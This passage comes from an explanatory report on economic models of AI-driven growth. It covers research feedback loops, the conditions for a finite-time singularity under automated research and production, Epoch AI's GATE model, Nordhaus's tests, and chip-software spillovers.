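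Robert Solow doubted that population is any better. Growiec reports that Solow pointed out that birth rates probably depend on the size of the population, and that social and environmental limits often make growth level off. Low fertility raises another problem for Jones's candidate, because even if the population changes in proportion to its size, income can grow exponentially only if the population is growing.

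Other economists defend the models that Jones criticises. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argue that innovation-driven growth without population growth is more general than the objection suggests. Growiec cites work from 2007 and 2008 by Joonkyung Ha, Peter Howitt and Jakob Madsen as evidence that the exact value these models require could plausibly hold in the production of knowledge. The estimates Jones reports suggest otherwise, since β is clearly above zero for nearly every technology.

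The same issue comes up in the debate about much faster growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu to a model in which output is exactly proportional to capital. An exponent of exactly 1 on capital gives steady exponential growth, but any exponent above 1 makes output infinite in finite time. A forecast of explosive growth may therefore rest on the wrong parameters, but it doesn't require an exact value. The knife-edge objection is more damaging to the moderate prediction that AI will hold growth at a constant rate forever.

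### AI that learns from its users

So far, growth has come from research. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, instead modelled AI that improves because people use it at work. The capability of AI, here written A, makes workers more productive and grows according to

growth rate of A = μE − δ

where E is the share of the workforce in employment, μ is the speed at which AI learns from them, and δ is the rate at which its performance deteriorates as errors accumulate. A constant number of users can therefore sustain exponential growth, as long as E stays above δ/μ.

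Whether AI keeps growth exponential after the population stops growing depends on what employers do with better AI. As AI becomes more capable, firms get more frequent chances to replace workers with it. When a firm gets such a chance, it first tries to renegotiate the worker's wage. If the worker and the firm together would gain more from continuing than the firm would gain from replacement, the worker stays at lower pay and the AI keeps learning from them. Otherwise, the firm replaces the worker, and the AI has one fewer person to learn from.

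In the outcome that Wang and Wong call "some AI", AI replaces the workers who train it until employment falls to δ/μ. Learning then only offsets deterioration, so AI's capability stops rising. In their main calibration to American data, this is the only lasting outcome with AI. Productivity rises more than threefold and employment falls by 23%, with about half of the job losses in the first five years.

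In the "unbounded AI" outcome, firms keep their workers, AI's capability grows forever, and employment ends up slightly higher than before, although workers receive a smaller share of income. An earlier version of the paper by Wang and Wong shows that both outcomes can exist for the same parameter values if replacing workers is moderately expensive or firms have a strong bargaining position. The economy could then reach either one, depending on what firms expect. If firms expect AI to keep improving, they value continuing jobs more, so they are more inclined to keep the workers AI learns from.

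The unbounded outcome also rests on an exact value. The learning equation contains no β: a worker adds the same percentage to the capability of an advanced AI as to that of a primitive one. If improvements became even slightly harder to find, the growth rate would be μE·A^(−β) − δ, and capability would stop rising at

A = (μE/δ)^(1/β)

even with every worker employed. Growth here would end completely instead of fading as a power law, because the AI would need a constant flow of new lessons just to offset its deterioration.

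## What happens when machines do all the research but people still make the goods?

When machines do all the research, new ideas raise output, and some of the extra output is invested in more machines, which do further research. If λ is greater than β, this loop makes income infinite at a finite date, even with a constant population. If β is greater, as economy-wide estimates suggest, long-run growth rises somewhat but still depends on population growth.

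### The loop from ideas to machines

Trammell and Korinek assume that machines can't replace people in making goods, so output is roughly proportional to A·L, where L is the number of people making them. If the economy spends a constant share of output on research machines, their number, K, also grows in proportion to A·L. Machines do all the research, so K takes the place of R in the idea production function:

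growth rate of A ∝ K^λ · A^(−β) ∝ (A·L)^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β) · L^λ

Doubling the stock of ideas, A, now affects its growth rate in two ways. It makes further ideas harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), and it doubles the number of machines doing research, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Growth therefore speeds up as ideas accumulate if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger.

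| | Constant population | Growing population |
|---|---|---|
| λ < β | Power law, fading towards zero | Exponential, at λn/(β − λ) |
| λ = β | Exponential | Double-exponential |
| λ > β | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |

### When β is greater than λ

On a balanced growth path, machines grow at the growth rate of ideas plus the population growth rate n. Setting λ times this sum equal to β times the growth rate of ideas gives

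long-run growth rate of A = λn/(β − λ)

When people did the research, the long-run growth rate was λn/β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is a third for the United States economy. At that value, automating research raises long-run growth from n/3 to n/2.

The increase comes from successive rounds of the loop. When λ/β is 1/3, a 1% gain in ideas raises the number of machines by 1%, which eventually raises ideas by another third of a percent. The next round adds a ninth of a percent, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. The total rises steeply as λ/β approaches 1. At a ratio of 0.9, each initial 1% becomes 10%, and the loop raises long-run growth from 0.9n to 9n.

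One-time changes also have larger effects. If the economy permanently quadruples the share of output it spends on research machines, the stock of ideas eventually reaches twice the level it would otherwise have had. Without the loop, a fourfold rise in research input would multiply the stock of ideas by only 1.6.

Growth could be much faster during the transition. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, the population grows by 1% a year, and machines do four times as much research as the people they replace. The growth rate of ideas jumps from 0.33% to 1.33%, then declines towards its new long-run rate of 0.5%, getting about halfway there in 32 years.

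With a constant population, growth still fades, but more slowly. The power law from the first section holds with β − λ in place of β. At β = 3, λ = 1 and a starting growth rate of 2%, the stock of ideas after a thousand years is 6.4 times its initial size, compared with 3.9 times if a constant number of people had done the research.

### When λ equals or exceeds β

If λ equals β, A drops out of the equation, and the growth rate of ideas is proportional to L^λ. A constant population then sustains exponential growth, as in Romer's model. With a growing population, the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

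If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A, and a constant population is enough for an explosion. Write ε for λ − β and g₀ for the growth rate just after machines take over research. The equation for ideas becomes

dA/dt = g₀ · A · (A/A₀)^ε

To solve it, consider A^(−ε), which falls as ideas accumulate. Differentiating it shows that it falls by the same absolute amount every year, εg₀ times its starting value. It therefore reaches zero at a finite date, and when it does, A is infinite. In full, the solution is

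A(t) = A₀ · (1 − ε·g₀·t)^(−1/ε)

with a singularity after 1/(ε·g₀) years. For an initial growth rate of 2% and ε = 0.5, this is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. The growth rate reaches 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90.

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth explodes, but the date depends on the difference λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the singularity is 100 years away. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the ratio is still 2, but the singularity is 500 years away. Even an accurate estimate of λ/β is therefore not enough to predict when an explosion would happen.

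A shrinking population can prevent the explosion if growth starts too slowly. When n is negative and λ is greater than β, the formula λn/(β − λ) is positive again, but it now gives the initial growth rate that ideas must exceed for their growth to explode. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year, this threshold is 1% a year. If ideas start out growing more slowly than that, the workforce whose output pays for the machines shrinks too fast for idea growth to accelerate, and the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling.

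### Machines take time to build

The calculation of 100 years assumes that the stock of machines always grows as fast as output. This is true when growth is constant, but when growth accelerates, the stock grows more slowly than output because it includes many machines bought when output was lower.

Aghion and colleagues therefore follow ideas and machines separately, in the second of their four examples of a singularity. They take λ to be 1 and the population to be constant. With s for the share of output spent on machines, and no depreciation, the equations are

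growth rate of A = θ · K · A^(−β)

growth rate of K = s · A · L/K

The next table compares the two versions for β = 0.5. In the two-equation version, ideas and machines both start out growing by 2% a year.

| Year | One equation: growth of ideas | One equation: stock of ideas | Two equations: growth of ideas | Two equations: growth of machines | Two equations: stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
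| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 3.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 16 |
| 100 | Infinite | Infinite | 5.2% | 3.9% | 26 |
| 150 | – | – | 15% | 11% | 1,780 |
| 177 | – | – | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Slower accumulation delays the singularity by 77 years. By year 150, the ratio of machines to output is less than a fifth of its starting value.

In their chapter, Aghion and colleagues prove that the delay can't become permanent when β is below 1. Suppose ideas and machines grew at the same rate. The ratio A/K would then be constant, and so would the growth rate of machines. But the growth rate of ideas would be proportional to A^(1−β), which keeps rising, so the two rates couldn't stay equal. Ideas must therefore grow faster than machines. In his annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones added that this is true "eventually". An economy that starts with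 very few machines adds to them quickly at first.

Next they multiply the two growth rates together. K cancels, which leaves

(growth rate of A) · (growth rate of K) = θ·s·L · A^(1−β)

Ideas grow faster than machines, so the square of the ideas growth rate is greater than this product. The growth rate of ideas must then rise at least as fast as A^((1−β)/2). This has the same form as the one-equation version, with half the exponent, and any positive exponent leads to a singularity. In the example, the exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which puts the singularity no more than 200 years away. For other values of λ, the same argument gives an exponent of (λ − β)/(1 + λ), which is positive whenever λ is greater than β.

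*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a more general proof that also covers economies where machines do some of the work of making goods. When they do none of it, the condition for an explosion is again that λ/β exceeds 1. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced the proof after Philip Trammell found an error in another of the chapter's examples.

The proof also shows that depreciation can't prevent the explosion. With the same initial growth rates, depreciation even makes it happen sooner. If machines wear out at 5% a year, the singularity in the example comes after about 140 years instead of 177. This is because replacing machines more often keeps the stock newer, so it follows current output more closely.

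Accumulation matters most when research suddenly speeds up. Suppose that machines do five times as much research as the people they replace, so the growth rate of ideas jumps from 2% to 10%. In the one-equation version, the singularity is then 20 years away. In the two-equation version, it is about 70 years away if the number of machines is growing by only 2% a year at the time. Spending a larger share of output on machines could shorten the delay, but that share can't rise indefinitely.

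### Would machines face the same diminishing returns?

The estimates of λ and β come from research done by people. The values may differ for research done by machines, and a change in either could move the economy across the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. The first is the burden of knowledge, meaning that as a field advances, a person needs longer to learn what others have already discovered. An AI that can absorb far more of the existing knowledge may largely avoid this problem. The second is that the easy discoveries come first. AI may be better at finding the remaining ideas, but it doesn't change what there is to find. β would therefore fall if the burden of knowledge explains most of the increasing difficulty, but might change little if the main reason is that the easy discoveries have already been made.

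In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, researchers make progress by combining existing ideas, which is difficult partly because a human brain can't consider large combinations at once. Trammell and Korinek infer that β may be lower for large AI models.

They also give a reason for λ to rise. A laboratory that wants more human intelligence has to hire more people, who exchange information slowly. With machines, it could instead build one larger system whose parts communicate much faster. The returns to extra research spending might then diminish more slowly, or even increase.

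Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as a larger share of the population has gone into research. A laboratory could avoid this by running many copies of its best AI model. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that λ/β would be about three fifths without the decline. That would raise long-run growth under automated research to 1.5n, three times the rate at a ratio of one third, but the ratio would still be below the threshold for an explosion.

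However, copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, but considers their current lack of diversity a severe limitation.

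None of these arguments includes an estimate of λ/β above 1 for the whole economy, though estimates for particular technologies, such as computer chips and AI software, do exceed 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore model separate research sectors that help one another.

### How much research can happen at once

λ allows for diminishing returns, but it still implies that enough machines could make progress as fast as anyone likes. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds.

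He therefore adds a limit on how much research effort is useful at one time. Better technology can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets a project use more computing power. Effective research input then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work.

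The consequences for the loop depend on how quickly the limit rises. Suppose it grows in proportion to A^k and holds research back from the start. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to A^(λk − β). In the example with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 2%, the one-equation version gives these results:

- If k is 1, the limit rises as fast as the number of machines, and the singularity is still 100 years away.
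- If k is 0.75, it is 200 years away.
- If k is 0.5, ideas grow by 2% a year forever.
- If k is below 0.5, growth fades.

We may learn little about k from historical data. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so the limit has rarely mattered. Automation could change this by making researchers abundant. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the limit moves.

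Trammell and Korinek consider a stricter version, in which the growth rate of ideas has a fixed maximum. Automating research then moves the economy closer to that maximum but never makes growth explode. They note that the estimates by Bloom and colleagues can't rule this out, because those estimates give only the ratio of λ to β, which could be the same whether both are substantial or both are close to zero.

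Research may also need information from the rest of the economy, such as how products perform in use or what workers learn on the job. If so, even a large number of highly capable virtual researchers would have to wait for ordinary business to produce it. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this information might grow in proportion to output. Research input would then still grow in proportion to A·L, as in the basic loop, even if computing power grew much faster.

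### Would research stay the only automated work?

Trammell and Korinek conclude that, at the economy-wide estimate of λ/β, automating research alone can't sustain even exponential growth if the population is constant. But they expect faster research to speed up the automation of all other work.

A temporary burst of research might be enough to let machines make the goods too. Suppose, for illustration, that they could do so once the stock of ideas had doubled. With β = 3, λ = 1, a constant number of human researchers and present growth of 1% a year, doubling the stock would take 233 years. If automation multiplied research input by ten, it would take 23 years with a constant number of machines, or 15 if their number grew in proportion to output. In both cases growth would already be slowing by then, but people would no longer need to make the goods.

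The research group Epoch AI expects automation to happen in a different order. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, it accepts that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. At a λ/β of one third, an increase that large could occur only during the transition, because long-run growth would rise by just a sixth of the population growth rate. But Epoch AI's main objection is that an AI able to do everything researchers do could already do most other jobs.

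To support this, it examined 14 tasks that make up the work of medical scientists and judged that only six, such as writing grant applications, require only abstract reasoning. Others involve preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials or directing long studies. It also used the language model GPT-4.5 to classify tasks in 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work requires physical presence or the ability to manage complex projects on a computer.

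Trammell and Korinek cite contrary evidence. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models among 11 groups of occupations. However, a job can be highly exposed because AI speeds up many of its tasks, even if a person still has to do the rest. Those remaining tasks may be weak links.

Epoch AI's case is stronger for physical tasks. AI agents may learn to plan and direct studies without much effect on other kinds of work, but robots that can run any laboratory could probably do many factory jobs too. An economy with fully automated research and no automation of goods production may therefore exist only briefly, or never. Research that needs only computers, including much of the work on AI software, could still be fully automated first.

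## What happens when machines also make the goods?

If machines can do all the work of making goods, including more machines, output grows in proportion to the number of machines. Growth can then continue without more people or new ideas, and if technology also improves, growth accelerates. If machines do the research as well, output becomes infinite at a finite date, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Partial automation can produce the same result, but only if machines can keep making up for a shortage of workers. Economic data up to 2025 show no sign that such an acceleration has begun.

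### Machines that build machines

As long as people make the goods, extra machines eventually run short of workers. Full automation removes this limit. Twice as many machines then make twice as many goods, so

Y = A · K

where K is the stock of machines and A is the amount each produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output and machines don't wear out, their stock grows at the rate s·A. For example, if machines produce a quarter of their own value each year and the economy invests 20% of output, growth is 5% a year. It stays at 5% with a constant population and no new ideas.

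An advance in technology now raises the growth rate itself, because that rate depends on A. If A grows at a steady rate, output grows double-exponentially. Aghion and colleagues give this as their first example of a growth explosion. Trammell and Korinek show that even if people save less as they get richer, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people also become less and less willing to postpone consumption.

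Suppose next that machines do the research too. The growth rate of ideas, g_A, is proportional to K^λ · A^(−β), so it changes at a proportional rate of λ·g_K − β·g_A, where g_K is the growth rate of machines. Since g_K equals s·A, it rises at the rate g_A. The two growth rates therefore rise in step when λ·g_K − β·g_A equals g_A, which gives

g_A = λ/(1 + β) · s · A

The economy tends towards this path because ideas that grow faster than this soon run into diminishing returns. The growth rate of ideas on this path is proportional to A, so growth is hyperbolic for any positive β. A higher β only delays the singularity, which comes (1 + β)/(λ·s·A₀) years after the start. With λ = 1 and machines initially growing by 5% a year, it comes after 30 years at β = 0.5, 80 years at β = 3 and 220 years at β = 10.

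The table compares output growth in the three cases, with β = 3 in the last row.

| Technology | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Improves by 1.25% a year | 6.25% | 10.6% | 14% | 19% |
| Machines do the research | 6.25% | 17% | 100% | Infinite at year 80 |

When people make the goods, automating research leads to an explosion only if λ is greater than β, and economy-wide estimates indicate that it isn't. Once machines make the goods, an explosion no longer depends on that comparison. If the number of possible inventions is finite, A eventually stops rising, but output still grows exponentially until land or energy runs short.

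Consumption may keep growing even if machines don't make everything. Trammell and Korinek describe a case, which they credit to Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, where machines build machines by themselves but consumer goods still need workers. If machines and workers combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.4 on machines, and the number of machines grows by 5% a year, consumption grows by 2% a year. Workers keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods. If σ is below 1 in the production of consumer goods, however, consumption stops rising unless technology makes the workers more productive.

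### Partial automation

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, machines can cause an explosion while people still do some of the work in both production and research. This is the third example that Aghion and colleagues give. With a constant population, the equations are

Y ∝ A · K^α

growth rate of A ∝ K^ξ · A^(−β)

In Zeira's version of the task model, α is the share of production tasks that machines do. The exponent ξ is λ times the share of research tasks that machines do.

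If the number of machines keeps pace with output, K is proportional to A · K^α, and solving for K gives

K ∝ A^(1/(1 − α))

A 1% improvement in ideas raises output by 1% at first. The extra output pays for more machines, which raise output by a further α percent, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − α) percent. Substituting this into the equation for ideas gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1 − α) − β)

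Growth is therefore hyperbolic if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential, and if the inequality is reversed, it fades as a power law.

The table shows how much research machines would have to do when β is 3.

| α | Rise in output from 1% better ideas | ξ must exceed | Share of research tasks, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 1.8 | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 0.9 | 90% |
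| 0.8 | 5% | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.3 | 30% |

At α = 0.4, roughly its value in rich economies today, even fully automating research would not produce a singularity. At α = 0.8, a singularity would be possible even if people still did 40% of research tasks. But it could still be far off. If α is 0.8, ξ is 0.7 and ideas initially grow by 1% a year, the singularity is at least 200 years away.

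Aghion and colleagues make an algebraic mistake in the last step of their original proof, where the exponents they collect do not add up to the one they report. The condition itself is correct, and Jones's more general 2026 proof covers it.

A more serious weakness is that the result requires σ to be exactly 1, because otherwise α changes as machines multiply. If σ is 0.5 and machines do 80% of production tasks, then with four machines per worker, 1% more machines raise output by 0.8%, as in the Cobb-Douglas case. With 40 machines per worker they raise it by 0.29%, and with 400 by 0.04%, so the feedback weakens as the economy grows. Most estimates put σ below 1, so the explosion under partial automation is best treated as a borderline case. At those values, an explosion requires machines to take over every task, or to keep taking over tasks as fast as their own numbers grow.

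### How full automation could arrive

Robin Hanson argued in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) that full automation could come from ordinary business decisions. In his scenario, intelligent machines are at first so expensive that firms use them only where they have the greatest advantage over people. As the machines get cheaper, firms use them for most jobs, and the economy grows about as fast as computing capacity improves. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, report his figures as growth of 4.3% a year before the change and about 40% after it.

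Hanson (1998) had already described two modes of growth in an earlier essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* In the slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, while in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits it. Extrapolating from past growth, Hanson expected the switch to the fast mode in about 150 years.

The machines don't have to get cheaper for this to happen. In a model that Trammell and Korinek base partly on Hanson's, a robot that can do any job has a fixed price. Firms first invest in equipment for their human workers, which raises wages. Eventually a robot earns as much as equipment of the same price. If capital's share of income is α, the two are equal when the price of the robot equals capital per worker times (1 − α)/α.

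Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $420,000 of capital per worker. With α = 0.3, a robot that could do everything an average worker does and lasted as long as other capital would be worth building for just under $1 million. A robot that cost four times as much would become worthwhile after about 70 years if capital per worker grew by 2% a year. Once robots are worth building, firms add robots and equipment together, and output is proportional to capital.

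Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* starts from the task model instead. As Trammell and Korinek explain, machines and people can become interchangeable before machines can do everything. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks, and each machine does as much as one person. If there are fewer than nine machines per worker, there are too few to do all of those tasks, so some people work on them too. An additional machine is then worth exactly as much as an additional person, and output is proportional to the total number of machines and people, whatever the value of σ.

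The economy then grows as if it were fully automated, but only while machines stay scarce in this sense. If machines per worker grow by 20% a year, the share of tasks that only people can do has to fall from 10% to 1% in about 12 years to keep machines scarce. If automation is slower, the remaining human tasks become weak links again.

Korinek and Suh also calibrated their model to economic data and assumed that machines take over all tasks by a finite date. In that scenario, wages rise, then fall to a low level and stagnate. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust. They are less sure about the final level, because past data can't be used to estimate how productive a person will be relative to a machine once machines can do everything.

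### The case for growth above 30% a year

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. This is a much weaker condition than growth that accelerates without limit. They give three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can replace people in most or all jobs.

Their main argument is the feedback described above. If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, and the condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

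α > 1 − λ/β

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the economy-wide λ/β at 0.32, so α has to exceed 0.68. This means that doubling all machines would only have to raise output by about 60%. Doubling all physical inputs should double output, so if machines can replace workers, only inputs that the economy can't produce, such as land, would bring α below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true value is well above 0.68, but acknowledge that it may not be possible to infer α in an automated economy from today's data.

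Their next argument assumes no technological progress at all. AI workers and ordinary capital combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, and the economy invests in both. If c is the cost of one AI worker, output grows by more than 30% a year when

c < $150,000 · s^(10/7)

They estimate c at $15,000, using Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 computations a second for the brain and assuming that software is as efficient as the brain. The economy would then have to invest only about 20% of its output, which Western countries have done.

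Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the calculation is sensitive to its inputs. At 10^16 computations a second, c is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Even at the lower cost, it would have to invest 40% if machines lost 30% of their value each year, which is realistic for chips that last about three years. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies. Industrial robots for work such as spot welding cost about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required investment would rise to about 83% of output before depreciation. But chips have been halving in price about every two and a half years, which would make them 16 times cheaper in a decade, and robots may get much cheaper too.

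Without better technology, it might also be harder to find uses for additional AI workers than for additional people. Doubling the human population doubles both the number of workers and the number of consumers, but additional AI workers would have to raise consumption per person. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that consumption per person has plenty of room to rise, because giving everyone in a typical country the living standards of its richest residents would raise output enormously without any new inventions.

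Finally, they argue that a large one-time rise in output could produce explosive growth if it came quickly. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 90% of tasks, output can rise up to a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise in less than 18 years would mean average growth of more than 30% a year, but over 80 years growth would average only 6%. They trust this argument less than the others because it assumes almost unlimited machine labour. They estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have simulated at most 100 million workers.

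They then consider nine objections:

- regulation
- inputs that the economy can't easily expand
- slow automation
- AI that does not reliably do what people want
- research that is harder than expected
- growth that official statistics miss
- a preference for goods and services provided by people
- the failure of earlier technologies to accelerate growth
- physical limits

They judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but overall they conclude only that such growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century if AI can do nearly all work.

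This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because if each of nine independent objections had a one in ten chance of being decisive, explosive growth would have only a 39% chance of surviving them all. Erdil and Besiroglu add that several of the objections depend on a low σ, so they are not independent and are more likely to all fail together. They consider a probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonable, but also warn against high confidence, because the forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

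### GATE

Epoch AI built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), to work out the path to full automation as well as the end point. The model has three parts.

The first part turns investment into effective compute, which is the available computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Chips and software each have an idea production function and an upper limit on their efficiency. It costs more to expand the supply of chips quickly than slowly.

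In the second part, the economy splits this compute between training AI systems and running them. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, up to 100%. The compute used to run the systems determines the number of digital workers for each task.

In the third part, digital workers, people, ordinary capital and a fixed input such as land together produce output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.6 by default, so the tasks still done by people limit output. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and different kinds of investment to maximize the average household's welfare over time.

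Epoch AI's March 2025 launch post for *GATE* reported that growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth under GATE's default settings can exceed 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks, and exceeds 30% when it can do 50% to 70%.

The speed of automation explains much of this. At GATE's default σ, automating 30% of tasks can multiply the economy's effective labour by at most about 2.5. If this takes five years, effective labour grows by up to about 20% a year, but if it takes 50 years, it grows by less than 2% a year. GATE's growth rates are therefore credible only if its automation timetable is realistic.

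Potlogea and Ho don't believe the timetable. The default simulation has growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest actual commitments, was for $500 billion. The planner invests so much because AI could eventually do the work of the world's workers, who earn about $50 trillion a year.

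To make the results more realistic, Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles. AI developers ignore part of the benefit that their research brings to others, investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to new ones. Growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and exceeds 30% around full automation. But investment in the model remains far above actual levels. The first two obstacles together lower initial investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output, and Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the remaining gap. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may see a flaw in the model.

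GATE overstates growth by letting disembodied AI replace workers in every task without robots, and understates it by holding all technology outside AI constant. Its developers held that technology constant partly because letting it improve would often make growth hyperbolic, and their method can't handle infinite consumption. GATE can therefore support the prediction of a large acceleration, but it can't show whether growth would continue to accelerate after full automation. Epoch AI explains in its guide to the model that the results depend on these assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

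### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) tested American data for several signs that such an acceleration was approaching. His central question was whether information technology could replace other inputs easily enough to drive growth by itself, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 1.

One test is whether people spend a growing share of their money on products that are quickly becoming cheaper, as they should if information can easily replace other goods. In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus compared changes in prices and spending across 89 categories between 1929 and 2012. He found that categories with falling relative prices tended to take a smaller share of spending instead. Even a growing share would not have been enough for a singularity, since he showed that unbounded growth also needs easy substitution in production.

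The other tests concern production. As machines replace workers, productivity growth should accelerate, and capital's share of income should rise towards 100%. Computers and software should make up more and more of the capital stock, and the price of capital goods should fall faster and faster.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth was slowing. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but so slowly that extrapolating them put a singularity about a century or more away. These were the only signs that pointed toward a singularity, two out of seven by Futurism's count when it reported on the first version of the paper in 2015.

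Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has extended the analysis to 2025, in work not yet published, and still finds that capital and labour are gross complements and that the modest rise in capital's share has other plausible causes. They also cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that language models had so far improved productivity only modestly.

This is good evidence that machines can't yet replace workers easily enough to drive growth by themselves. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen if AI becomes able to do all work, because most of the signs could appear very late. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that when tasks are complements, automation at a constant pace has most of its effect near the end. Suppose σ is 0.5 and abundant machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year. Output grows by 2% a year at the start, by only 4% after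 50 years, when half the tasks are automated, and by 20% after 90 years, when 90% are. Nordhaus's productivity test would detect little for the first 50 years.

Trammell and Korinek add that economic statistics might give almost no warning of an explosion that began with automated research. Investment could be an earlier sign. In GATE, the economy spends heavily on chips and data centres well before AI does much useful work. An economy in which machines build machines would first need many more factories for robots and computers. They report that an examination of the robot and computer supply chains, done alongside the 2025 update, found little evidence of such an expansion.

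## Can software and chips that improve each other tip the economy into explosive growth?

Better software and better chips could together make growth explosive while people still do most tasks. Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at automating 13% of tasks, but they assume AI can keep making up for a shortage of people in the other 87%. Software research alone, with a fixed stock of chips, is close to the borderline between progress that speeds up and progress that fades.

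### Two sectors that help each other

The economy-wide β of about 3 is an average over very different technologies. For computer chips, β is only about 0.2. AI depends mainly on chips and software, so the average may be a poor measure of the feedback that matters most. Davidson and colleagues therefore give each research sector its own stock of ideas and its own β, and let progress in one sector speed up research in the others.

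The simplest case has two sectors. Let S be the efficiency of AI software. H, which stood for human researchers in earlier sections, is now the computing power that a dollar buys. If each technology helps research on the other,

growth rate of S ∝ H^u · S^(−β_S)

growth rate of H ∝ S^v · H^(−β_H)

The exponents u and v measure the spillovers between the sectors. As in the two-stock model of Almeida and colleagues, growth explodes if each round of the feedback is larger than the last. Here a round multiplies a gain by (u/β_S) · (v/β_H), so the condition is

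u · v > β_S · β_H

Davidson and colleagues use β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, which makes the right-hand side 0.2. Spillovers of 0.5 in each direction would be enough, since their product, 0.25, exceeds 0.2. If chips had a β of 3.1, the same spillovers would be much too weak.

Automation creates spillovers of this kind. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and so can chips that provide twice as much computing power for the same money. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to S·H. Suppose they do a share f_S of the tasks in software research and f_H of those in chip research, while a constant number of people do the rest. With a Cobb-Douglas function and λ = 1,

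growth rate of S ∝ (S·H)^(f_S) · S^(−β_S)

growth rate of H ∝ (S·H)^(f_H) · H^(−β_H)

Each sector now also helps itself, which reduces the effective difficulty of finding ideas to β_S − f_S in software and β_H − f_H in chips. If both are still positive, growth explodes when the product of the spillovers, f_S·f_H, exceeds the product of these two differences. Multiplying out gives

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

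If AI does 10% of the tasks in both kinds of research, the sum is 0.6 and growth does not explode. At 17% the sum is 1.02.

Davidson and colleagues use a more general test when there are many sectors. It starts with a table that lists, for every pair of sectors, how much a 1% gain in one eventually adds to the other. Applying the table to an initial set of gains gives the second round of gains, applying it again gives the third, and so on. After enough rounds, the gains normally keep the same proportions to one another, and each round multiplies all of them by the same number, called the table's largest eigenvalue. Growth explodes if this number exceeds 1. In the example with AI researchers, every gain works through the same AI workforce, so the largest eigenvalue is the sum on the left of the inequality.

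### Output that pays for more AI

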